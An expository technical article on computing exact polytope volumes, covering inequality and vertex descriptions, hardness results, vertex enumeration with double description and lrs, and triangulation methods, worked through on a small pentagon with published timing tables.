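# Computing the exact volume of a polytope by triangulation and signed decomposition

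## What an exact volume is and what its calculation starts from

A polytope is a bounded region of d-dimensional space with flat sides. In the plane it is a convex polygon, and in three dimensions it is a solid such as a cube or a pyramid, with analogues in higher dimensions. Its volume generalizes area and ordinary volume to d dimensions, scaled so that a cube with sides of length 1 has volume 1. One can estimate this volume by scattering random points over a larger region of known volume and counting how many land inside the polytope. Exact algorithms instead calculate the volume from the polytope's geometry, without sampling.

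### Two descriptions of one region

There are two standard ways to describe a polytope. The inequality description, often called the H-representation, is a system Ax ≤ b, with one row of A and one entry of b for each inequality. The polytope is the set of points x that satisfy every inequality. The vertex description, often called the V-representation, is a finite list of points whose convex hull, the smallest convex set containing them all, is the polytope. In *Basic Properties of Convex Polytopes*, Henk, Richter-Gebert and Ziegler (2017) give the equivalence of the two descriptions as the main theorem of the subject: every bounded region with an inequality description also has a vertex description, and vice versa.

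A pentagon small enough to check by hand comes from Lawrence (1989), in *Polytope Volume Computation*. Its inequality description is

x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0, −x1 + x2 ≤ 2, x2 ≤ 4, 3x1 + 2x2 ≤ 15,

and its vertex description is (0,0), (5,0), (7/3,4), (2,4), (0,2). Each vertex is a point where two of the inequalities hold with equality and the other three still hold. The lines x2 = 4 and 3x1 + 2x2 = 15 cross at (7/3,4), for instance, which satisfies everything else. The lines x1 = 0 and x2 = 4 cross at (0,4), which breaks −x1 + x2 ≤ 2, so that point is not a vertex.

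A face of a polytope is the set of points where some linear function reaches its maximum over the polytope. Faces can have any dimension below d. A vertex has dimension 0, an edge has dimension 1, and a facet has dimension d−1. A facet is also the part of the boundary where one non-redundant inequality holds with equality. In the plane, edges and facets are the same, and the pentagon has five.

Two special classes of polytope matter a good deal for the choice of method. A polytope is simple if every vertex lies on exactly d facets, and simplicial if every facet is a simplex. A k-dimensional simplex is the convex hull of k + 1 points in general position, such as a segment, a triangle or a tetrahedron. Every polygon, including the pentagon, is both simple and simplicial, and the two classes first differ in three dimensions. A cube is simple because three facets meet at each vertex, but its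 facets are squares, so it is not simplicial. An octahedron is simplicial because its facets are triangles, but it is not simple, since four of them meet at each vertex. A pyramid on a square base is neither.

The cube and the octahedron generalize to every dimension and are the two standard extremes for the relative numbers of inequalities and vertices. The d-dimensional cube is the set where −1 ≤ xj ≤ 1 for every coordinate. This takes 2d inequalities, and the cube has 2^d vertices. The d-dimensional octahedron, or cross polytope, is the convex hull of the points at +1 and −1 on each axis. It has 2d vertices and 2^d facets, one for each choice of signs in ±x1 ± … ± xd ≤ 1. In dimension 20, each shape has one description with 40 entries and another with 1,048,576. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but Enge (2020), in *[Re] Volume computation for polytopes*, points out that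 they are not equivalent for an algorithm that has to read or produce them.

The number of inequalities does not determine the number of vertices either. According to formulas in Gritzmann and Klee's *Computational Convexity*, a simple polytope with 20 facets in dimension 10 can have as few as 92 vertices or as many as 4,004. The 10-dimensional cube, which also has 20 facets, has 1,024.

### From a determinant to the area of the pentagon

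Exact methods rest on the fact that the volume of a simplex is easy. If its vertices are v0, v1, …, vd, the volume is

|det(v1−v0, …, vd−v0)| / d!

The absolute value of the determinant is the volume of the slanted box whose edges from v0 run to the other vertices, and the simplex fills 1/d! of that box.

The triangle with vertices v0 = (5,4), v1 = (5,0) and v2 = (7/3,4) has difference vectors v1 − v0 = (0,−4) and v2 − v0 = (−8/3,0). Their determinant is −32/3, and dividing its absolute value by 2! gives an area of 16/3. The triangle is right-angled with legs 4 and 8/3, and half the product of the legs gives the same area.

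That triangle is one of two corners cut from the rectangle 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 5, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 4 to form the pentagon. The rectangle has area 20. The inequality 3x1 + 2x2 ≤ 15 removes the triangle on the right, of area 16/3. The inequality −x1 + x2 ≤ 2 removes a triangle at the upper left with vertices (0,2), (0,4) and (2,4), of area 2. The pentagon's area is therefore 20 − 16/3 − 2 = 38/3, the value in Lawrence's report.

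### Who wants such a number

People who need the exact volume of a polytope mostly want it to calculate a probability. If a point is equally likely to lie anywhere in a region, the chance that it satisfies some further linear conditions is a ratio of two volumes.

In voting theory, for example, four candidates allow 24 rankings, so the result of a large election can be described by the share of ballots with each ranking. These 24 shares add up to 1, so they give a point in a simplex of dimension 23. Candidate A beats candidate B if a majority of ballots rank A above B, which is a linear inequality in the shares. The results in which A beats all three rivals therefore form a polytope inside the simplex. If all election results are equally likely, the probability that some candidate beats all the others is four times the fraction of the simplex that this polytope fills. The Condorcet paradox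 occurs when no candidate beats all the others. *Computations of volumes and Ehrhart series in four candidates elections* (2017) quotes its probability as 331/2048, about 16.2%, so A's polytope must fill exactly 1717/8192 of the simplex.

Other uses are less related to probability. The volume of a polytope is the integral of the constant function 1 over it, and Lawrence notes that the decomposition used for volume also works for integrals of other functions. In combinatorics, *On the volumes of the elliptope, metric polytope, and cut polytope* (2026) compares the sizes of families of polytopes indexed by a number n, using exact volumes for small n and estimates from a sampling program for larger n.

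In AI safety, exact volumes can measure how often a neural network breaks a rule. Suppose the permitted inputs fill a box, and the rule is that some output must stay below a threshold. A yes-or-no verifier determines whether any input in the box breaks the rule. Dividing the volume of the inputs that break it by the volume of the box gives the share that do. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) describes the exact version of the task as finding a set of polytopes that cover precisely the inputs with a given kind of output.

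Polytopes arise from the structure of a ReLU network. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a vector, and replaces every negative entry of the result with zero; the last layer only multiplies and adds. Once we fix which neurons have a positive output and which have output zero, the network computes a single affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. The inputs that produce this pattern are the solutions to a list of linear inequalities, one per neuron. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in use. The one that suits volumes defines a region as the set of all inputs with the same pattern, provided that set has the full dimension of the input space. Lower-dimensional sets have volume zero, so excluding them doesn't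 change the total volume. A region can be unbounded, but the part inside a box of permitted inputs is a polytope, except that some boundary points may be missing. In one of their examples, a network with inputs x and y computes −x on the region where 0 < x < y. Inside the square with corners (±1, ±1), that region is a triangle of area 1/2.

### No sampling, or no rounding

"Exact" has two meanings that are easily confused. An exact algorithm uses no sampling. An exact result is a number free of rounding error, and an exact algorithm produces one only if the arithmetic is exact too. When all the entries of A and b are rational, so is the volume, and a program that calculates with fractions can print 38/3. The same algorithm in floating-point arithmetic prints something close to 12.6667 if all goes well, which is not always the case. A table of timings that Enge reprints from a study of the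 late 1990s marks several volumes as computed incorrectly, though none of the algorithms uses sampling.

*Computations of volumes in five candidates elections* (Bruns and Ichim, 2021) compares results at different levels of exactness. Five candidates can be ranked in 120 ways, so the polytopes have dimension 119. For the probability that some candidate beats all the others, Bruns and Ichim's program Normaliz produced an exact fraction, with a 69-digit numerator and a 70-digit denominator, equal to about 0.7526. They then repeated the calculation in a mode that keeps 100 decimal digits and gives a bound on the error. The bound was below 10^−93, and the two answers differed only in the last four of the 100 decimals. For some related probabilities, they compared their figures, accurate to at least 14 decimals, with earlier estimates from random sampling, which were correct to two, three or four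 decimals.

For many purposes, four decimals are enough and an exact fraction is unnecessary. Simple random sampling works worst when the polytope fills only a tiny part of the region being sampled. The cross polytope fills 1/d! of the cube around it, so in dimension 10 a random point of the cube lands in it about once in 3.6 million tries. Better sampling schemes avoid this problem. Exact fractions can be impractical too. Lawrence constructed polytopes with rational inequalities for which the number of digits in the volume's denominator grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the input, so just writing down the answer can be the bottleneck.

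### Why no method is fast on everything

Dyer and Frieze (1988), in *On the Complexity of Computing the Volume of a Polyhedron*, proved that computing the volume from the facets alone, or from the vertices alone, is as hard as computing the permanent of a matrix. The problem is therefore #P-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Few people believe such a method exists, so a single program that is fast for every polytope in every dimension is unlikely.

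The volume of a cube is trivial to compute, but *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes* (2026) points out that cutting the cube with a single extra inequality makes computing the exact volume #P-hard. *An FPTAS for the Volume of a V-polytope* (2016) starts from Khachiyan's corresponding result for the vertex description, that computing the volume of the convex hull of a cross polytope and one well-chosen point is #P-hard. Randomised algorithms, however, can approximate the volume of any polytope in polynomial time.

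The hardness also depends on letting the dimension grow. *Some Algorithmic Problems in Polytope Theory* lists exact volume as solvable in polynomial time for any fixed dimension. The dimension is in the exponent, however, so the computation can still be impractical. *Robustness of Stable Matchings When Attributes and Salience Determine Preferences* (2026) uses a volume to measure how robust a matching is. It gives an exact algorithm with running time n^O(m), where m governs the dimension of the pieces, and describes it as impractical for m above 5.

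The theorem concerns the worst case over all polytopes, so it does not contradict the computations in dimension 119. A particular polytope may have structure that an algorithm can use. The election polytopes are simplices cut by at most eight further inequalities, and Bruns and Ichim name the number of those inequalities, not the dimension, as the critical size. Their largest cases still needed a computing cluster. Which structure helps depends on how the algorithm decomposes the polytope.

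Triangulation methods cut the polytope into non-overlapping simplices and add up their volumes. Signed methods add and subtract the volumes of simplices or cones that may overlap and extend outside the polytope. These are arranged so that everything outside the polytope cancels, much as subtracting two triangles from the rectangle gave the area of the pentagon.

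## Preparing the input: redundant inequalities, flat polytopes and finding the vertices

Both families of methods assume that the input describes a bounded region with an interior. Lawrence's pentagon is such a region, but a system Ax ≤ b from an application may have no solutions, an unbounded solution set, or a solution set that lies in a hyperplane and so has volume zero. Linear programming, which maximizes a linear function subject to linear inequalities, can detect each of these cases before the volume calculation starts.

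### Empty, flat or unbounded

A single linear program tests for emptiness and flatness together. It has one extra variable, t:

maximize t subject to Ax + t·1 ≤ b,

where 1 is a column of ones. For a given x, the largest possible t is the smallest gap between the two sides of any inequality. If the maximum is positive, some point has room on every side and the region has full dimension. If it is zero, solutions exist but none has any room, so the region is flat. If it is negative, there are no solutions. Avis and Jordan (2024), in *Parallel Redundancy Removal in lrslib with Application to Projections*, use this program as the first step in cleaning up a system that they know to have solutions.

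For the pentagon, the maximum is 2, at the point (2,2). Adding x2 ≥ 4 leaves only the top edge, from (2,4) to (7/3,4), and the maximum falls to 0. Adding x2 ≥ 5 instead makes the maximum −1/2, and the polytope is empty. In floating-point arithmetic, a maximum of 10^−9 could mean a flat polytope or a very thin one, so this test is worth doing with exact fractions.

A flat region has at least one hidden equation, an inequality that holds with equality at every solution. Its volume is zero, so the calculation can stop there unless the user wants the volume within the flat region. Each independent equation then eliminates one variable. In the four-candidate election, this reduces the 24 ballot shares to 23 variables. Eliminating a variable multiplies all volumes inside the hyperplane by the same constant, so it may change a single volume but not the ratio of two volumes.

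A non-empty region is bounded exactly when every coordinate has a finite maximum and minimum, so solving 2d linear programs tests for boundedness. Programs that list vertices also detect unbounded regions. Avis (2025), in *Excursions in Polyhedral Computation using lrs*, deletes the inequality x3 ≤ 1 from the unit cube and runs lrs, a program that converts between the two descriptions. The output has four vertices and a ray in the direction (0,0,1), and any such ray means that the region has no finite volume.

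### Redundant inequalities

An inequality is redundant if the others imply it. To test c·x ≤ β, Fukuda (2004), in *Frequently Asked Questions in Polyhedral Computation*, maximizes c·x subject to all the other inequalities and c·x ≤ β + 1. This relaxed inequality only keeps the maximum finite. The original inequality is redundant exactly when the maximum is at most β. On the pentagon, x1 + x2 never exceeds 19/3, so an extra inequality x1 + x2 ≤ 7 would be redundant. The inequality x2 ≤ 4 is not redundant, because without it x2 can reach 21/5.

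Redundant inequalities don't change the volume but can slow the calculation considerably. The worst are those that touch the polytope. For example, the line x1 + x2 = 19/3 passes through the pentagon's vertex (7/3, 4), where two other lines already cross. A vertex where more than d inequalities hold with equality is called degenerate, and degenerate vertices are the main difficulty in what follows. The added inequality makes the pentagon's description degenerate, although the pentagon is still a simple polytope.

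A program has to delete redundant inequalities one at a time. If a system contains the same inequality twice, each copy is redundant given the other, and a program that tests both against the full system and deletes both gets the wrong region. Hidden equations can make such duplicates look different, so Avis and Jordan first find the equations and use them to eliminate variables. They then divide each row by its greatest common divisor and sort the rows, which puts duplicates next to each other.

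The classical method solves one linear program per inequality, each containing almost the whole system. Clarkson's method keeps the programs small by testing each inequality only against those already known to define facets. If these do not imply the inequality, the linear program returns a point that satisfies them all but violates the inequality. The segment to that point from an interior point, which the flatness test supplies, leaves the polytope through a facet not yet on the list, barring ties. On a system of 40,000 inequalities of which only 261 were needed, Clarkson's method took 83 seconds and the classical one 2,814. On a system with almost no redundancy, the times were 165 and 203 seconds.

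Removing redundant input first usually saves time, but not always. The same tests include a list of 303,965 points in dimension 4, of which 24,405 were vertices. Converting the full list directly to inequalities took under 17 hours on one core, whereas removing the redundant points took more than two days on a somewhat slower machine, even with Clarkson's method.

### Which methods need the vertices

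Finding the vertices can be the slowest part of the calculation, so it makes sense to check first whether the chosen method uses them. The methods below are the ones Büeler, Enge and Fukuda compared in *Exact Volume Computation for Polytopes* (2000), whose timings Enge reprints.

| Method | Input |
|---|---|
| Boundary triangulation, Delaunay triangulation | vertices |
| Cohen and Hickey's triangulation, the authors' hybrid method | vertices and inequalities |
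| Lawrence's formula for simple polytopes | vertices and inequalities |
| Lawrence's formula with perturbation | inequalities |
| Lasserre's recursion | inequalities |

The perturbed version of Lawrence's formula takes only inequalities as input, but it runs lrs internally to enumerate every vertex. Lasserre's recursion is the only method in the table that does not enumerate the vertices. The methods that need both inequalities and vertices also need the incidences (which vertices lie on which facets).

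Vinci, the program from that study, chooses a method according to the files it finds. Its manual page puts the vertices in the .ine file and the inequalities in the .ext file, but Enge, who co-wrote the program, has them the other way round. Enge's version fits the names, since .ext stands for extreme points.

### How many vertices there can be

One could look for vertices by trying every choice of d inequalities out of m, solving for the point where they hold with equality and checking it against the rest. With 30 inequalities in dimension 10 that makes 30,045,015 choices. Most of them fail, because McMullen's upper bound theorem limits a d-dimensional polytope with m facets to

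C(m − ⌊(d+1)/2⌋, m − d) + C(m − ⌊(d+2)/2⌋, m − d)

vertices. Here C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For d = 10 and m = 30 this gives C(25,20) + C(24,20) = 53,130 + 10,626 = 63,756. For d = 20 and m = 40 it gives 40,060,020.

Some polytopes reach the bound, but Fukuda thinks such inputs hardly occur in practice. In dimension 4, the bound for m facets is m(m−3)/2 vertices, or 498,500 when m is 1,000. If the facets are tangent to a sphere at random points, the expected number of vertices is only about 6.8m for large m.

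### The double description method

The double description method, which Motzkin and colleagues devised in the 1950s, adds the inequalities one at a time and keeps the list of vertices up to date. It is the method behind cddlib, the library version of Fukuda's program cdd. It starts from a few inequalities whose vertices are easy to find, such as d+1 that form a simplex. Each new inequality then takes three steps, which *An Iterative Vertex Enumeration Method for Objective Space Based Vector Optimization Algorithms* (2019) sets out:

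1. Sort the current vertices into those strictly inside the new inequality, those on its boundary and those outside.
2. For each edge that joins an inside vertex to an outside one, add the point where the edge crosses the boundary.
3. Delete the outside vertices.

For the pentagon, we can start with the triangle x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0, 3x1 + 2x2 ≤ 15, whose vertices are (0,0), (5,0) and (0,15/2). The inequality x2 ≤ 4 cuts off (0,15/2), and the two edges from that vertex cross the line x2 = 4 at (0,4) and (7/3,4). Next, −x1 + x2 ≤ 2 cuts off (0,4), and the two edges from that vertex cross the line −x1 + x2 = 2 at (0,2) and (2,4), which completes the pentagon.

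The second step requires knowing which pairs of vertices are joined by an edge. The segment from (0,4) to (5,0) also crosses the last line, at (10/9,28/9), but it is a diagonal, so the crossing point is not a vertex. *Optimizing the double description method for normal surface enumeration* (2008) describes two tests. The combinatorial test accepts a pair if no other vertex lies on all the facets they share. The algebraic test accepts a pair if the inequalities that hold with equality at both vertices have rank d−1, which means that the solutions of those equalities form a line. The algebraic test doesn't slow down as the list of vertices grows, but Fukuda and Prodon reported better results with the combinatorial one, which often stops early.

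The method's weakness is that the intermediate polytopes can have far more vertices than the final one, depending on the order of the inequalities. According to *Attempting the impossible* (2024), a careless order can make an intermediate vertex list exponentially longer than the final one. The program also has to hold the whole list in memory, and *Computational topology with Regina* (2012) notes that finding all the edges with the combinatorial test takes time cubic in the list's length.

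### Reverse search

lrs works differently and stores almost nothing. It is based on the simplex method of linear programming, which moves from vertex to vertex along edges, always improving a linear objective, until it reaches the best vertex. With a fixed rule for choosing the next edge, every vertex has exactly one path to the best one, and together these paths form a tree. Reverse search starts at the best vertex and walks the tree backwards.

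On the pentagon, the rule "move to the neighbour with the lowest value of x1 + x2" leads from (7/3,4) to (5,0) and then to (0,0), where x1 + x2 is smallest. From (2,4) it leads to (0,2) and then to (0,0). The search starts at (0,0) and moves to a neighbour only if the rule leads from that neighbour back to the current vertex. It therefore moves to (5,0) and then to (7/3,4). It does not continue to (2,4), because the rule leads from there to (0,2), so it reaches (2,4) later through (0,2). The search finds each vertex exactly once without storing the vertices it has visited.

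The branches are independent, so different processors can work on them. *mplrs* (Avis and Jordan, 2015) describes a parallel version that reuses the lrs code almost unchanged.

### Degenerate vertices and lexicographic perturbation

lrs moves between bases rather than vertices. A basis here is a set of d inequalities that determines a vertex. A vertex where k inequalities hold with equality can have as many as C(k,d) bases, and has only one when k = d. Avis gives the example of an upside-down pyramid whose square top has corners (±1,±1,0) and whose apex is (0,0,−1). Four sloping facets meet at the apex and any three of them determine it, so it has four bases.

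The simplex method can cycle endlessly among the bases of one vertex. Lexicographic perturbation prevents this by loosening the inequalities by tiny, unequal amounts. It replaces the right-hand sides b1, b2, b3, ... with b1 + ε, b2 + ε², b3 + ε³, ..., where ε is positive and so small that each power is negligible next to the one before. No point then satisfies more than d inequalities with equality, and every degenerate vertex splits into several ordinary ones very close together.

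On the pyramid, number the sloping facets so that 1 and 2 face each other in the x1 direction, and 3 and 4 in the x2 direction:

x1 − x3 ≤ 1 + ε, −x1 − x3 ≤ 1 + ε², x2 − x3 ≤ 1 + ε³, −x2 − x3 ≤ 1 + ε⁴.

Adding the first pair gives x3 ≥ −1 − (ε + ε²)/2, and adding the second pair gives x3 ≥ −1 − (ε³ + ε⁴)/2. The second bound is higher, so facets 3 and 4 meet first, in a short edge, and facets 1 and 2 cut off its two ends. The apex therefore splits into two vertices, with bases {1,3,4} and {2,3,4}. This matches Avis's run of lrs, which visits two of the four bases.

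The program treats ε as a symbol and stores the coefficients of 1, ε, ε² and so on separately. It compares two quantities by the first coefficient in which they differ. Setting ε to zero recovers the original vertex exactly.

Perturbation guarantees that the search ends, but it can still leave an enormous number of bases. The double description method lists a degenerate vertex only once, however many facets meet there. The usual advice is therefore to use lrs for simple or nearly simple polytopes and double description for very degenerate ones. Avis and Jordan (2015) tested this advice on one processor in *Comparative computational results for some vertex and facet enumeration codes*. Normaliz, the program used for the election polytopes, also uses double description. Times are in seconds.

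| Polytope | Inequalities | Vertices | Bases per vertex | lrs | cdd | Normaliz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| perm10 | 1,022 | 3,628,800 | 1 | 2,230 | over a week | 1,025 |
| fq48-19 | 48 | 119,184 | 66 | 252 | 437 | 41 |
| mit | 729 | 4,862 | 283 | 496 | 368 | 175 |
| cp6 | 368 | 32 | 151 million | 1,762,156 | 1,463,829 | 138,162 |

The advice about simple polytopes holds up fairly well, but the advice about degenerate ones looks weaker. On cp6, the most degenerate polytope in the set, Normaliz, which uses double description, was nearly 13 times as fast as lrs. However, Normaliz starts with 64-bit integers and switches to longer ones only if a number overflows. With long integers throughout, as in the other two programs, it took 1,518,785 seconds, which was faster than lrs by well under a fifth. A parallel run of lrs on 1,200 cores finished the same problem in about 42 minutes.

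To find out how degenerate a polytope is, Avis and Jordan suggest running lrs for a few minutes and comparing the number of bases with the number of vertices. For nondegenerate polytopes, reverse search takes time polynomial in the combined size of the input and output. In 2004, Fukuda knew of no algorithm with this property for polytopes in general.

A rounding error can corrupt the list of vertices if it puts a vertex on the wrong side of an inequality. Fukuda warns that the floating-point version of cdd is much faster than the exact one but may give a wrong answer. Löhne (2020), in *Approximate Vertex Enumeration*, developed a version of double description that tolerates approximate vertices, but the proof that it works needs strong extra conditions above dimension 3.

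### What the conversion costs

Büeler, Enge and Fukuda timed the conversions in both directions in 1997, and Enge repeated the timings on a laptop in 2020. The table gives some of the results, in seconds.

| Polytope | Facets | Vertices | To vertices, 1997 | To vertices, 2020 | To inequalities, 1997 | To inequalities, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-dimensional cube | 20 | 1,024 | 2.7 | 0.023 | 36 | 0.26 |
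| rh-10-25 | 25 | 7,724 | 380 | 3.7 | 44,000 | 530 |
| Fm-6 | 59 | 177 | 13,000 | 100 | 6,600 | 180 |
| ccp-6 | 368 | 32 | 4,400 | 22 | 2,000 | 4.4 |
| rv-10-14 | 177 | 14 | 510 | 6.5 | 5.1 | 0.015 |

Converting the shorter description of a polytope into the longer one usually takes less time than the reverse. The 10-dimensional polytope rh-10-25 has 25 facets and 7,724 vertices, and recovering the inequalities from the vertices took 44,000 seconds, over twelve hours. The study's hybrid method then computed the volume in 390 seconds. In 2020 the two steps took 530 and 6.7 seconds, so faster hardware had hardly changed their ratio. For Fm-6, a metric polytope of dimension 15, finding the vertices took 13,000 seconds and computing the volume took 12.

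These times also depend heavily on the program. Enge used lrs for the easy direction and a program called pd for the hard one. Judging by its dimension and its numbers of facets and vertices, ccp-6 is the cp6 of the earlier table. pd found its vertices in 22 seconds, whereas lrs had needed 20 days. According to a note in the 1997 table, cdd was at least 100 times faster still on this polytope, which is hard to reconcile with the 17 days it took in Avis and Jordan's test. A different insertion order may explain the discrepancy.

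Someone who has only the vertices may not need a separate volume program. Avis (2001) explains in *Volume of polytopes* that lrs can give the exact volume as a by-product of converting vertices to inequalities, because the bases it visits correspond to the simplices of a triangulation.

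## Cutting the polytope into simplices

Once a program has triangulated the polytope, as lrs does to compute volume, the rest is arithmetic, with one determinant for each simplex. A single determinant takes little time to compute, so the running time depends mostly on the number of simplices and the work of finding them.

### Joining the boundary to an interior point

The most direct construction has three steps:

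1. Choose a point p in the interior of the polytope.
2. Cut every facet into simplices of dimension d−1.
3. Join each of these simplices to p.

Every ray from p leaves the polytope exactly once, so the resulting d-dimensional simplices cover the polytope without overlapping.

The pentagon's facets are edges, which are already simplices. We can take p to be (2,2), the point from the flatness test. Joining it to the bottom edge gives a triangle with base 5 and height 2, so its area is 5. The other four triangles, taken anticlockwise, have areas 10/3, 1/3, 2 and 2, so the pentagon's area is 38/3.

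In higher dimensions the second step is the difficult one, unless the polytope is simplicial. One solution is to move the vertices by tiny, unequal amounts, much as lexicographic perturbation moved the inequalities. For example, if one corner of a cube moves slightly outwards, each of the three squares that meet there splits into two triangles. After enough such moves, every facet is a simplex. Moving the vertices back then gives a triangulation of the original boundary.

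Qhull, a widely used program for convex hulls, computes volumes in essentially this way. It multiplies the (d−1)-dimensional area of each facet by the facet's distance from an interior point, divides by d and adds up the results. Barber, one of its developers, gave an example with 200 random points in six dimensions in a mailing-list post, *volume of a k-simplex* (2002). Their convex hull had 155 vertices and 9,280 facets, and Qhull computed it in 0.65 seconds. Barber described the approach as practical up to about dimension 8.

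### The Delaunay triangulation

In a Delaunay triangulation, no vertex lies inside the sphere through the vertices of any simplex. The manual page for Qhull's *qdelaunay* explains how the program finds one by computing a convex hull one dimension higher:

1. Give each vertex an extra coordinate equal to x1² + … + xd². This lifts the vertices onto a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface in d+1 dimensions.
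2. Compute the convex hull of the lifted points.
3. Keep only the facets on the underside of the hull, and drop the extra coordinate.

The underside has exactly one point above each point of the polytope, so its facets cover the polytope once when projected back down.

The pentagon's vertices (0,0), (5,0), (7/3,4), (2,4) and (0,2) have heights 0, 25, 193/9, 20 and 4. Three of them form a triangle on the underside if the plane through their lifted copies passes below the other two lifted vertices. The plane through the lifted copies of (0,0), (5,0) and (0,2) is z = 5x1 + 2x2. Its height is 18 at (2,4), below 20, and 59/3 at (7/3,4), below 193/9, so this triangle belongs to the triangulation. The triangle (0,0), (2,4), (0,2) does not, because its plane z = 6x1 + 2x2 has height 30 at (5,0), above the lifted vertex at 25.

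The full result is:

| Triangle | Area |
|---|---|
| (0,0), (5,0), (0,2) | 5 |
| (5,0), (7/3,4), (0,2) | 22/3 |
| (7/3,4), (2,4), (0,2) | 1/3 |

The areas again add up to 38/3. The empty spheres make Delaunay triangulations useful for other purposes, but they don't help with volume because any triangulation gives the same total. Constructing a Delaunay triangulation also involves the extra work of computing a convex hull in one more dimension.

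The method also fails to cut the cube into simplices. Every coordinate of a vertex of the unit cube is 0 or 1 and so equals its own square, which means the lifted height x1² + … + xd² equals x1 + … + xd. This is a linear function, so all the lifted points lie in one hyperplane, and the underside of the hull is a single facet that projects to the whole cube. The same thing happens to every polytope whose vertex coordinates are all 0 or 1, including many of the standard test cases from combinatorics. It also happens to the cross polytope, since all its vertices are lifted to height 1.

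By default, Qhull merges such regions. In an example from the manual, four points on a circle inside a square produce eight triangles and one quadrilateral. The option Qt cuts merged regions into simplices afterwards. The option QJ instead moves the input points by small random amounts before the calculation, which the manual describes as less accurate. Qhull's areas and volumes are only approximations when it has merged facets, so one of these options or a program with exact arithmetic is a better choice for computing a volume.

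The number of simplices also depends on where the points lie. According to Qhull's manual, in three dimensions it grows with the square of the number of points when they are evenly spaced on half a spiral, but roughly linearly when they are random. Qhull does not support medium-sized inputs in nine or more dimensions.

### Cohen and Hickey's recursion

The point p in the first construction can also be a vertex of the polytope. The simplices over the facets that contain p are then flat and have volume zero, so they can be skipped. On the pentagon, moving p from (2,2) to (0,0) reduces the number of triangles from five to three.

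One of the methods that Cohen and Hickey, in *Two Algorithms for Determining Volumes of Convex Polyhedra*, published in 1979 applies this idea recursively, to the polytope and then to its faces:

1. If the face is a single point, stop.
2. Otherwise, choose a vertex v of the face and list the facets of the face that do not contain v.
3. Triangulate each of these facets by the same procedure, and join v to every simplex in the result.

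The pyramids cover the whole polytope. For any interior point x, the ray from v through x leaves the polytope through some facet. If that facet contained v, it would also contain the segment from v to the exit point, so x would be on the boundary. The facet therefore does not contain v, and x lies in the pyramid that joins v to it.

For the pentagon and v = (0,0), three edges miss v. With one vertex at the origin, the determinant involves only the coordinates of the other two:

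| Edge | Area of the triangle with (0,0) |
|---|---|
| (5,0) to (7/3,4) | (5·4 − 0·7/3)/2 = 10 |
| (7/3,4) to (2,4) | (7/3·4 − 4·2)/2 = 2/3 |
| (2,4) to (0,2) | (2·2 − 4·0)/2 = 2 |

The total is 38/3, as before.

Choosing the vertices by a fixed order, such as always taking the first one on the list, ensures that neighbouring simplices meet along whole faces. Calculating the volume does not require this, because pyramids over different facets never overlap, however each facet is divided. A program can therefore choose the most convenient vertex in every face.

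### Adding one vertex at a time

Normaliz builds its triangulations starting from the vertices, with a method that Bruns (2022), in *Polytope volume in Normaliz*, calls the program's primal algorithm. Normaliz uses this algorithm only if none of its more specialized methods looks suitable. The algorithm produces a lexicographic triangulation, which depends on the order of the vertices.

The main step comes from a convex hull algorithm called beneath-beyond, which Barber, Dobkin and Huhdanpaa, in *The Quickhull Algorithm for Convex Hulls*, also use as the basis of Qhull. Start with a simplex formed by d+1 of the vertices. Then, for each new vertex v:

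1. Find the facets of the current hull that are visible from v, meaning that v lies on their outer side.
2. Join v to the simplices that cover the visible facets, and add the new simplices to the triangulation.
3. Update the hull by deleting the visible facets and joining v to the edge of the visible area.

Going round the pentagon anticlockwise from (0,0), the method starts with the triangle of area 10. One edge is visible from the next vertex, (2,4), and joining the two adds a triangle of area 2/3. The vertex (0,2) then adds the triangle of area 2. Cohen and Hickey's method gave the same triangulation. A different order can give a different triangulation. Adding the vertices in the order (0,0), (7/3,4), (0,2), (5,0), (2,4) gives triangles of areas 7/3, 10 and 1/3.

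A new vertex can add several simplices at once. Suppose we build the octahedron by adding the vertices (1,0,0), (−1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1), (0,−1,0) and (0,0,−1) in that order. The first five form a square pyramid made of two tetrahedra, whose base is split into two triangles. The base is visible from the last vertex, which adds a tetrahedron under each triangle. The four tetrahedra each have volume 1/3, so the octahedron's volume is 4/3.

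Barber and colleagues note that beneath-beyond, which adds vertices and keeps track of facets, is the dual of the double description method. Like lrs, beneath-beyond can therefore give the inequalities and the volume in a single run.

Bruns timed the primal algorithm on a server with 44 cores, using 32 threads. In the table, cr stands for cross polytope. The polytopes A543 and A553 come from the study of contingency tables in statistics, and lo-6 describes the possible orderings of six objects.

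| Polytope | Dimension | Vertices | Facets | Simplices | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cr-20 | 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 8.5 s |
| cr-28 | 28 | 56 | 268 million | 134 million | 42 min |
| A543 | 35 | 60 | 29,387 | 103 million | 24 s |
| lo-6 | 15 | 720 | 910 | 5.8 billion | 19 min |
| A553 | 42 | 75 | 306,955 | 9.2 billion | 45 min |

The dimension is a poor guide to the difficulty, since the 15-dimensional polytope took far longer than the 35-dimensional one. The number of simplices is a better guide, but it doesn't fully predict the difficulty either. A543 and cr-28 have similar numbers of simplices, yet cr-28 took about 100 times as long and needed 194 GB of memory instead of 1.6 GB. The most likely reason is that the method has to keep updating the hull, which for cr-28 has 268 million facets when finished.

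### How many simplices a cube needs

On a d-dimensional cube, Cohen and Hickey's recursion always produces d! simplices, whichever vertices it chooses. To prove this, let N(k) be the number of simplices it produces for a k-dimensional cube. Each vertex lies on k of the cube's 2k facets, one for each coordinate, so the other k facets miss it. Each of these is a cube of dimension k−1, which the recursion cuts into N(k−1) simplices. Joining the vertex to them does not change their number. Therefore

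N(k) = k · N(k−1).

A one-dimensional cube is a segment, which is already a simplex, so N(1) = 1 and N(d) = d!.

For d = 3 this gives six tetrahedra. The SageMath manual page *Base class for polyhedra* shows such a triangulation for the cube with corners (±1,±1,±1). All six tetrahedra contain the vertex (−1,1,1), and their bases are the triangles formed by cutting each of the three square faces that don't contain this vertex in two. Each tetrahedron has base area 2 and height 2, so its volume is 4/3, and the total is 8.

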